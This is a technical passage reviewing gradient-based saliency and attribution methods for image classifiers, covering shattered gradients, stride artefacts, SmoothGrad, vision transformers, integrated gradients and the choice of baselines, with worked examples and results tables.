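With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the weights of all units whose switching point lies below the input. Increasing the input adds one random weight at a time, so the derivative follows a random walk, and neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives because their sums share most terms. With 24 layers, a plot of the derivative against the input looks like white noise, in which the derivative at one input doesn't help predict the derivative at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call this effect *shattered gradients*.

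They also derived how fast the similarity disappears. By the chain rule, a gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, provided every unit on the path is on. When the weights are random with mean zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so two gradients can resemble each other only through paths that are active for both inputs. Suppose that each input turns on half of the units in a layer, and that a quarter are on for both. After L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio:

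(1/4)^L ÷ (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

For ten layers this is about 0.001.

A residual network (resnet) has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The two inputs share the skip path completely and the layer's own path only half, so each layer multiplies the correlation by (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = ¾. That is still exponential decay. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, slows it to roughly

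1/(β√L)

where β is a factor that scales down each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1 (the formula is only approximate, and would give 1 in the second case). A plain network of that depth has a correlation indistinguishable from zero. They found the same contrast in convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 photographs. The gradients of different pictures lost their common structure as plain networks got deeper, but residual networks kept it even at 50 layers.

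Balduzzi and colleagues state that their analysis "applies at initialization", meaning to untrained networks with random weights. They expect shattering to decrease during training, and they name its effect on training as an open problem. Later papers often cite the result as the explanation of noisy saliency maps, but it doesn't fully support that claim, because people explain the decisions of trained networks and the formula doesn't give a number for those.

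The assumption that two inputs have only a quarter of the units on in common also matters. That is the overlap expected if coin flips decided which units were on, and two nearly identical photographs would overlap much more. If the two inputs share a fraction q of the units that are on, the same path counting gives a correlation of q^L for L layers. At 50 layers, the correlation is 0.61 for q = 0.99 and 0.005 for q = 0.9. Depth therefore magnifies small differences in which units are on, but the size of this effect for a given pair of pictures depends on q, which would have to be measured.

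Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the depth of their convolutional networks had little effect on how grainy the maps were. In the retraining experiments described earlier, however, extra depth made the maps of different copies less alike. ResNet50 is the standard test case for noisy maps even though it has skip connections and batch normalisation, which should protect it. Though limited, the plot by Smilkov and colleagues is still the more direct evidence that derivatives fluctuate after training.

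### Grids from strides and pooling

Some of the noise has a regular pattern. Convolutional networks shrink the picture as they process it, often by moving the filter two pixels at a time instead of one (a *stride* of 2). Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show the effect with a filter of four weights:

(1, 1; 1, −1)

The semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row. Take a picture of 4 by 4 pixels. At stride 2 the filter lands on four separate blocks, and for the top-left block it computes

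x₁₁ + x₁₂ + x₂₁ − x₂₂

The other three blocks work the same way. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so that weight is the derivative of the sum of the four outputs with respect to that pixel. Rows 1 and 3 of the gradient are (1, 1, 1, 1), and rows 2 and 4 are (1, −1, 1, −1). The map is a regular grid, and it is the same for every image. At stride 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in a different output. Its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the map would be uniform there.

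Real networks more often use a 3-by-3 filter at stride 2. Away from the border, the filter then applies one, two or four of its nine weights to each pixel, depending on the pixel's position, so some pixels have more paths to the output than others.

Max-pooling also adds gaps to the attribution map, as well as jumps when the image changes. Suppose a 2-by-2 block holds the values 0.70, 0.69, 0.30 and 0.20. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the 0.70 and nothing to the other three. If the 0.69 rises to 0.71, the whole gradient moves to it. Average-pooling would give each value a quarter of the gradient in both cases.

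In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this reaches the finished maps. They computed attributions for 1,000 images with many methods and averaged the power at each spatial frequency. Maps from methods that use the gradient had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that only hide parts of the picture and observe the output. Maps from Grad-CAM and related methods, which use gradients from only the last layers, were in between.

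They then traced the gradient backwards through a ResNet50, layer by layer. High-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step and stayed about level within each block of layers. When they replaced the downsampling operations with average-pooling, the jumps shrank and a visible checkerboard pattern faded. An untrained ResNet50 gave nearly the same curve as the trained one, which is good evidence that the curve's shape comes from the architecture rather than from training. VGG16, an older network without skip connections, behaved similarly, and reducing the stride of its max-pooling to 1 lowered the high-frequency power.

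Muzellec and colleagues emphasise max-pooling in their conclusions. But in the ResNet50 they replaced both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions, so that experiment can't show how much each contributed. The stride experiment in VGG16 suggests that skipping positions accounts for part of the effect.

If the high frequencies are an artefact, removing them should make the maps more faithful. Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the attribution. They chose the cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method by trying a range of values on 1,280 images, and tested the result on 1,280 others. To measure faithfulness, they inserted pixels into an empty picture in order of attribution score and tracked the class probability, then did the same while deleting pixels from the full picture in that order. The faithfulness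 score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

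Filtering improves scores substantially on ResNet50, and the filtered gradient takes only about 0.9 seconds for 100 images. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the picture, scores higher at 0.41 but takes more than ten minutes. Filtering doesn't always help, though. It lowered the score of integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. It also made little difference on ResNet50 to VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

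A second measure of faithfulness barely changed for ResNet50. It deletes random sets of pixels and checks whether the classifier's score falls in proportion to their attributions. Muzellec and colleagues suspect, with good reason, that this measure favours grainy maps. Maps of random specks scored 0.31 on it and maps of random blobs only 0.14, although neither kind depended on the network.

Another experiment, meant to show that the high frequencies carry little information, used the gradient to predict how the network's output would change after a small step. Predictions from the filtered gradient were nearly as accurate as those from the full one, but their accuracy depends on the direction of the step. If the step alternated from pixel to pixel like the high-frequency waves removed by the filter, the filtered gradient would predict no change even where the output does change.

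Herdt and colleagues found a hint that the network really does respond unevenly. They replaced the strided convolutions in a trained ResNet50 with smoother downsampling and trained the replacements to reproduce the original outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 76.05% against 76.15%, and the gradients in the hidden layers were much smoother. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the new maps scored about 2% better than the originals on the insertion test but about 12% worse on the deletion test. They suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels, because strided convolutions count some pixels more than others. If so, part of the grid correctly describes the original classifier, and the smoother map describes a slightly different classifier.

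### Averaging over noisy copies

The method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, SmoothGrad, deals with jumps by averaging over them. It adds random noise to the picture, computes the saliency map, repeats this n times with fresh noise, and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + g_k)

Each g_k is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The SmoothGrad paper recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond about 50 samples. On the 0-to-255 scale, that σ is about 25 to 50, so the copies are visibly grainy, unlike the pictures on the path in the paper's plot.

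The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found its maps consistently more coherent than the plain gradient's, and the effect was largest for objects against a uniform background. They also report that the best noise level varies from image to image.

*What SmoothGrad computes* has an exact description. Define a new function whose score is the average of the network's scores over all noisy copies of a picture:

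S̃(x) = E[S(x + g)]

The gradient of S̃ is E[∇S(x + g)], because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so with infinitely many samples SmoothGrad is the plain saliency map of S̃. Averaging makes a ReLU switch on gradually instead of abruptly. If a unit's input is z and the noise reaching it has standard deviation s, the unit is on in a fraction Φ(z/s) of the copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For z = 0.1 and s = 0.2, that fraction is 69%, so the unit passes on 69% of the gradient on average, compared with all of it in the plain method.

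Averaging multiplies an oscillation of S with frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). Oscillations that repeat every σ vanish almost completely, while those that repeat every 10σ keep about 82% of their amplitude. Even so, *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) described the reason for SmoothGrad's success as unknown.

These waves run along changes in pixel *values*, whereas FORGrad filters waves that run across *positions* in the map, so the two kinds of filter remove different noise. In the example with the four-weight filter, the gradient is the same grid for every picture, so averaging it over noisy copies leaves it unchanged. The difference between the filters may explain why adding FORGrad raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness on ResNet50 so much, from 0.23 to 0.37.

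Other noise remains because the sampling is imperfect. With 50 samples, the random error in the average map is still about 14% (1/√50) of the spread between single maps. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces more of the noise to samples that fall outside the valid range of pixel values. For instance, a black pixel becomes "darker than black" in half the copies. The 2024 preprint of *AdaptGrad* reports that some noise persists even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit.

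A more basic objection is that SmoothGrad explains S̃ rather than the original classifier, and the two can differ greatly. In the network with 1,024 pieces, the output moves between 0 and 1 within a fraction of one brightness step. Averaged over noise of 10%, the output is close to ½ over most of the range and the gradient is close to zero, so SmoothGrad would present the pixel as irrelevant even though the network is extremely sensitive to it.

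Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the gradients of S and S̃ the "explanation gap". They estimate it as the change a method makes in the map's expected frequency. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 for their ReLU network on Imagenette, but changed it by only 0.005 for the network trained with a smooth activation. That network's plain gradient was already smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. The researchers take this as an argument for building smoother networks instead of smoothing explanations afterwards. The estimate is crude, because a map that highlighted entirely the wrong place would have an estimated gap of zero if it were equally grainy.

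The objection matters most to a reader who wants to know how the network reacts to imperceptible changes. A reader interested in visible changes may reasonably prefer S̃ if the network still classifies the noisy copies correctly, which is easy to check.

### SmoothDiff

SmoothGrad's other drawback is that it is slow, since 50 samples take 50 forward and backward passes. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, introduced SmoothDiff, which approximates the same average much faster. A network's gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, and SmoothGrad estimates the expected value of this product by sampling. SmoothDiff instead takes the expectation of each layer's matrix separately. A convolution's matrix is the same for every noisy copy, so only the non-linear layers need averaging. Hill and colleagues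 report a speed-up of more than two orders of magnitude. The comparison is presumably with a SmoothGrad that uses many more than 50 samples to reach similar precision, since 50 samples take only about 50 times as long as a single gradient.

Splitting an expectation in this way is exact only if the layers vary independently. Suppose two successive units are each active in half of the noisy copies, and always in the same half. The path through both is open in half of the copies, but multiplying the two averages gives a quarter. If the units are never active together, the path is always closed, but the product is still a quarter. Successive layers depend on each other, so the split probably introduces some error.

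*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses a closely related shortcut. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the hard ReLU switch in the backward pass with a soft one based on Φ(z/s), which also assumes that units vary independently. It softens max-pooling too, so that smaller inputs receive some of the gradient. When this backward pass replaced the ordinary gradient in four explanation procedures, tested on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it did better in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation. The independence assumption seems good enough to be useful, though it may be wrong in detail.

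### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max-pooling and usually no ReLUs. Their standard activation function, GELU, is a smooth curve without ReLU's crease. In measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues on ImageNet, the expected frequency of the plain gradient was 0.222 for a vision transformer and 0.263 for ResNet50. SmoothGrad changed the transformer's value by only 0.001 and ResNet50's by 0.017. When they compared transformers with ReLU and with GELU, the rest of the architecture made more difference than the activation function. Transformers also have skip connections and normalisation, which slow shattering in residual networks, but the proofs by Balduzzi and colleagues cover only fully connected ReLU networks.

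The stride problem does carry over to transformers. A transformer's first step applies the same weights to every patch of the picture, typically 16 by 16 pixels. This is a convolution with a 16-by-16 filter at stride 16, so each pixel lines up with only one position in the filter, as in the four-weight example. The gradient in every patch is a mixture of the same learned patterns, and two patches that receive the same signal from the layers above have identical gradients.

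*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares a transformer with two residual networks and finds a visible patch structure only in the transformer's maps, even after averaging over 20 noisy copies. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small benefit of filtering for transformers to the absence of pooling and striding. They overlook the first layer, which splits the image into patches, although its 16-pixel grid may well be too coarse for a filter aimed at fine detail to remove.

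Transformers also have a source of noise of their own. An attention layer replaces each patch's data with a weighted mixture of the data from all patches, and it computes the weights from the picture. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write such a layer as L(X)X, where X is the input and L(X) is the set of weights it produces. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) · X

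When a layer's weights depend on its input, the layer's derivative has two parts. The first is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the weights would shift if the input changed. The second can be much larger than the first. For example, suppose a layer multiplies a single number x near 1 by a weight of 0.5 + 0.01·sin(1000x). The weight stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but its derivative ranges from −10 to 10, so the derivative of the whole layer ranges from about −9.5 to 10.5. The derivatives of normalisation layers and smooth activations have the same two-part form.

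DAVE drops the second part. This still leaves the patch grid, so Wróbel and colleagues rotate the picture slightly, compute the map, rotate the map back, and average over 50 such versions with a little noise added. Because the grid stays fixed while the picture turns, the averaging blurs it out. On a test of whether the strongest attribution lies on the right object, DAVE scored 66% for one transformer (DeiT-III), against 54% for the best competitor and 31% for SmoothGrad, whose maps still showed the patch grid.

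A version of the objection to SmoothGrad applies here. If a small change to a pixel would redirect the network's attention, the second part of the derivative describes real behaviour, and a map that omits it no longer describes sensitivity. Wróbel and colleagues accept this because they want to explain how the network processed the picture it was given. The shortcut behind soft switches also assumes independence, which Satkiewicz and colleagues consider less plausible where attention and normalisation make units depend on one another. They therefore soften only hard switches and leave the attention and normalisation layers unchanged.

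The Swin transformer computes attention within local windows, which restricts how gradients can flow between them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) warn that this can leave artefacts along the window borders. They tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably predict their rankings on transformers. A method that gives clean, faithful maps on ResNet50 therefore has to be tested again on each new architecture.

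## Integrated gradients: saturation, baselines and noise along the path

SmoothGrad and related methods measure gradients at or near the image, so they can't help where the network's output is flat. Researchers call this flatness saturation, and it gives important features gradients near zero. Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered the problem in 2009.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

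f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. This suggests that the input is irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, here x = 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

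### Saturation in a trained classifier

The method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), which studied GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet. The network classified one photograph as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network was using those areas in an unexpected way, or the gradient was a poor guide to importance. To find out which, the group blacked out those areas. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the gradients of the altered picture still lay mostly off the camera.

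They concluded that the gradient was at fault. Blacking out those areas showed that the decision didn't need them, but it is too large a change to show that the gradient was wrong about the effect of tiny changes.

At a probability of 0.9938, the softmax itself flattens the output. By the two-class formula, it multiplies the gradient of the score difference by only about 0.006. To see whether the network saturates as well, Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed 30 random ImageNet pictures by multiplying their pixel values by a factor α, from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The probability levelled off for all 30 pictures, including those whose final probability was well below 1, and for most it did so at around α = 0.2. The class scores before the softmax and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that important features have sizeable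 gradients early in training and saturate once the network has learned them well.

For the reflex camera, the gradients at low α were large and concentrated mainly on the camera. At high α they were close to zero, and a larger share of them was in the area above the camera. A gradient map computed at the original picture therefore shows only the small gradients at the end of the path.

### The formula and completeness

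Let x′ be the baseline and x the picture. The straight path between them is

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′)

with α running from 0 to 1. Along this path pixel i changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule the output S changes at the rate

dS/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂S/∂x_i

where the derivatives are those at x(α). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

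S(x) − S(x′) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x(α))/∂x_i dα

The term for pixel i is that pixel's integrated gradient. The terms add up to the difference between the outputs at the picture and at the baseline, a property called completeness. S can be a class score or, as in the original papers, a probability.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), multiplying each derivative by its feature earlier gave contributions that added up to 2 instead of 1. At a point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives equal α, which averages ½ along the line, so each feature gets ½ and the contributions add up to 1.

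The creases in a ReLU network, where its gradient is undefined, don't affect integrated gradients if the path only crosses them. The 2017 paper assumes only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak. For example, max(x₁, x₂) meets this condition, but the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along a crease, where the partial derivatives don't exist.

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the difference in output, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check this gap and add points if it is too large.

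Completeness lets us read attributions as shares of the output if the output at the baseline is near zero. In a network that predicts whether a molecule binds to a protein, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. Integrated gradients also exposed a design fault in a related network, where several carbon atoms received exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. The network had only one convolution layer, too few to take the neighbours properly into account.

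The 2016 study compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient on photographs in two ways. One was an ablation test, in which Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, about 10% of the picture, 100 at a time. Averaged over 150 pictures, the network's output fell further when they ranked pixels by integrated gradients than by the plain gradient. They warn that the blacked-out pictures look unnatural, and that the output may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like them.

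The test also favours their method in a way they don't mention, because they blacked out pixels and also used black as the baseline. Integrated gradients always assigns zero to a pixel that is already black, so that pixel never ranks near the top. It can rank highly under the plain gradient, and blacking it out then changes nothing.

The other comparison used 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box in 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. But attribution outside the object isn't necessarily an error, as in the butterfly example for Rectified Gradient.

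### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found that no experiment they could think of separated three possible faults: unnatural test pictures, a misbehaving network and a misbehaving attribution method. They therefore argued from axioms, that is, properties that any attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
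- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. (The paper calls this Sensitivity(b).)
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Completeness, as above.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

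The gradient and guided backpropagation both violate sensitivity, as the example with one ReLU shows for the gradient. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but violates implementation invariance. This is because it combines differences between two points layer by layer, and the chain rule holds for derivatives but generally not for such differences.

The uniqueness argument has two steps. Friedman proved in 2004 that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method integrates gradients along a path, not necessarily straight, from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry for every function.

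This holds only for methods that use a single path. An average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The best-known example, the Shapley–Shubik method, switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched on, whichever that is. The 2017 paper concedes that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients, instead singles the method out by requiring attributions to stay consistent when the coordinate system that describes the input changes.

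Friedman's theorem was about sharing costs, and integrated gradients is the same method as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which dates from 1974. Suppose two departments need 1 and 3 units of a service, and supplying q units in total costs q², so the bill for all 4 units is 16. At that level of demand, the cost is rising at a rate of 8 per unit. Charging both departments that rate would bring in 8 + 24 = 32, twice the bill. Aumann–Shapley instead charges the average rate as both demands grow proportionally from zero, which is 4 per unit, so the departments pay 4 and 12. In a classifier, the pixels correspond to the departments and the output corresponds to the bill.

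The analogy is imperfect because an absent pixel, unlike zero demand, has no obvious meaning. All the axioms take the baseline as given, and none of them rules out a noisy map.

### Why the maps are still noisy

For a photograph of a house finch in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), integrated gradients highlights the bird but also scatters bright specks over the background. The paper traces much of this noise to the integration path.

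At every point on the path, the gradient has one part that points along the path and another that points across it. Only the part along the path changes the output as α increases, so completeness does not limit the part across. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the full gradient as an order of magnitude larger than the part along the path. In their example, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large. If a typical image saturates at α = 0.2, as in the 2016 study, about 80% of the evenly spaced points lie where the output barely changes, and nearly everything the method adds up there comes from the part across the path.

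Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let

S = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 10(x₁ − x₂)

and let both pixels go from 0 to 1. They brighten together, so the second term stays at zero and the output rises by 1. But the gradient is (10.5, −9.5) everywhere, so the attributions are 10.5 and −9.5. They satisfy completeness, yet each is about ten times as large as the change they are supposed to explain.

The parts across the path would largely cancel if they pointed in a random direction at each step. With 100 independent steps, their average would shrink to about 10% of its original size. But Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of the path tend to resemble each other. If any two steps had a correlation of only 0.1, 33% of the original size would remain after 100 steps, and 32% would remain even after infinitely many. Taking more steps makes the integral more accurate but can't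 remove this noise.

By the dummy axiom, a pixel that never affects the output gets an attribution of exactly zero, so a bright speck means that the network responds to that pixel at some point on the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the affected pixels spurious and say that they don't contribute to the output. In the two-pixel example, brightening pixel 1 alone raises the output by 10.5 times the change. The specks are misleading because the network may respond only in dimmed copies of the photograph, and to single-pixel changes that the path never makes.

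### Guided Integrated Gradients

If the straight path picks up noise, another path might pick up less. Kapishnikov and colleagues would like the path that minimises the total size of everything added along the way:

Σ_i ∫ |∂S/∂x_i · dx_i/dα| dα

Finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so their method, Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), builds a path greedily:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
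2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move those pixels towards their values in the photograph and leave the rest alone.
4. Multiply each moved pixel's derivative by the distance it moved, and add the result to its attribution.
5. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every pixel matches the photograph.

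Pixels with large derivatives move later, because their derivatives may have shrunk by then. For example, let S = x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂, and suppose for simplicity that each step moves one pixel all the way from 0 to 1. The derivatives are initially 1 and 5, so pixel 1 moves first and receives an attribution of 1. This reduces pixel 2's derivative to 0, so pixel 2 receives an attribution of 0. Along the straight line, the attributions would be −1.5 and 2.5.

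The guided result looks tidier but isn't clearly better. Blacking out pixel 1 in the finished picture raises the output from 1 to 5, so pixel 1 was lowering the output. Its negative score on the straight line reflects this, but its guided score of 1 does not.

A guided path can stray far from the straight one and pass through very odd pictures. To limit this, the method can force the path through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. With many anchors, the result approaches ordinary integrated gradients. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single picture can't run in parallel.

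Kapishnikov and colleagues first tested Guided IG on closed paths, from a photograph through two random points and back to the start. They argue that the correct attribution is zero for every pixel, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Across 200 ImageNet pictures with 50 paths each, Guided IG's squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. This is weak evidence, since Guided IG is designed to keep attributions small and small attributions score well on this test.

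They also checked how well the maps matched objects that people had marked. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. All the methods in the table that need a baseline used a black image.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
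| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |

Integrated gradients does worse than an edge detector on Open Images, a dataset of ordinary photographs. Guided IG does better than integrated gradients on such photographs, and averaging over noisy copies of the image helps even more. The best results came from combining Guided IG with XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. On retinal scans, where the signs of disease are small, averaging makes the attributions worse and Guided IG needs anchor points.

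Agreement with human markings is weak evidence of faithfulness, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also revealed the parts of each picture with the highest attributions to the network and recorded how quickly its confidence returned. With a mixture of black and white baselines, Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546 on the Inception network and integrated gradients scored 0.499. Grad-CAM, whose maps are much coarser, scored 0.739.

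Guided IG satisfies completeness, sensitivity, dummy and implementation invariance. It also preserves symmetry. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which concerns a fixed path used for every function, because a guided path depends on the function. That dependence makes guided IG lose linearity. The last example can be split into x₁ + 5x₂ and −5x₁x₂. The guided attributions of the first part are 1 and 5. In the second part the pixels tie at every step and move together, so each gets −2.5. The sums are −1.5 and 2.5, but the guided attributions of the whole were 1 and 0. A user therefore can't subtract the guided map for "shih-tzu" from the one for "husky" and expect a map of what separates the two. The paper doesn't claim linearity, and it leaves additivity for later study.

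### The black baseline

The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, so a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution even if it affects the network's output. With a black baseline, black objects therefore receive no attribution, as in maps that multiply the plain gradient by the pixel values. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) show this with a Doberman, whose black coat receives no attribution while the white background does.

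The choice of baseline can change the whole explanation. In the earlier three-pixel example, recoding white as zero changed the contributions completely. The two sets are exactly the integrated gradients for a black and a white baseline. Both satisfy completeness, but their totals differ (0.3 and −1.7) because each set explains the difference from a different baseline image.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black baseline partly because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They require a baseline to have an output near zero and carry no signal. An output near zero isn't enough on its own. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can drive its output for "elephant" to zero, but attributions relative to that picture would partly describe the microscope. They acknowledge that an image of random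 noise would also meet both requirements, but expect a black image to show edges more cleanly.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend a black baseline. They argue that people and models both read a picture from its pixel values, for which zero is the natural starting point. They admit that a black picture doesn't give a zero output. For example, the object detector DETR still draws boxes and assigns class scores when the picture is entirely black. They therefore use the outputs for a black picture as the output baseline, so that the attributions explain only the difference. This is consistent with completeness, but the case for zero is weak. Zero means black only because of how image files code brightness, and people don't see black regions, such as a Doberman's coat, as missing data.

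### Other baselines

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) that every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

With a blurred baseline, the missing information is fine detail. Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) replaces the straight-line path with a series of progressively less blurred copies of the photograph. The outline of a dark object still appears in the map, because blurring changes the pixels there. But blurring barely changes the middle of a large uniform area, so the interior of a big black object can still be missing from the map.

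Another option is to average the attributions over several baselines. Expected Gradients draws them from real pictures, so no colour always gets zero attribution. But averaging can still leave blind spots. For a linear classifier, averaging over a black and a white baseline is the same as using mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets zero. In the tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, the score of integrated gradients on ImageNet rose only from 0.655 with black to 0.667 with black and white and 0.689 with two random baselines. On retinal scans, the same changes lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.824 and 0.791.

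A counterfactual baseline is a version of the picture that the network would place in another class. IG² makes one by repeatedly changing the original picture so that its activations in the network's second-to-last layer become more like those of a reference picture from that class. The successive pictures form the path, and the last one is the baseline. A pixel scores highly only if the gradient for the class and the gradient that drives the change are both large.

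Such a baseline can show the importance of something that isn't in the picture. A handwritten 1 differs from a 7 partly because it lacks the stroke at the top left. That area is black, so a black baseline gives it zero attribution, whereas Zhuo and Ge found that IG² highlighted it. However, the IG² map explains only why the image is classified as a 1 rather than a 7, and this explanation changes with the reference.

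*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a "perfect" counterfactual baseline for medical images as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the scan only in a minimal set of pixels that cause the scan's prediction. All other pixels get zero attribution because they equal the baseline. But constructing this baseline requires finding those pixels first, which is what the attribution was supposed to do.

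A neutral prediction can also define the baseline. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposed a baseline meant to be uninformative in this sense. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies no baseline picture and instead targets a uniform prediction, in which every class has the same probability. The method sets milestones between the current prediction and the uniform one, evenly spaced by the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It then changes the pixels step by step to follow the milestones. If a network starts out certain of one class among 1,000, the halfway milestone gives that class a probability of about 52%. The even spacing is meant to counter saturation by making the prediction change steadily instead of all at once near black.

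Martino and Tschiatschek compared these methods on 1,001 ImageNet pictures and six networks. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The insertion and deletion tests work as in the FORGrad experiments, but use a blurred picture instead of an empty one. The magnitude test is an insertion test that also checks whether the share of attribution restored so far matches the share of confidence regained.

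| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Magnitude (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| Guided IG | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.551 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.507 |
| IG² | 0.424 | 0.233 | 0.492 |
| Blur IG | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.562 |

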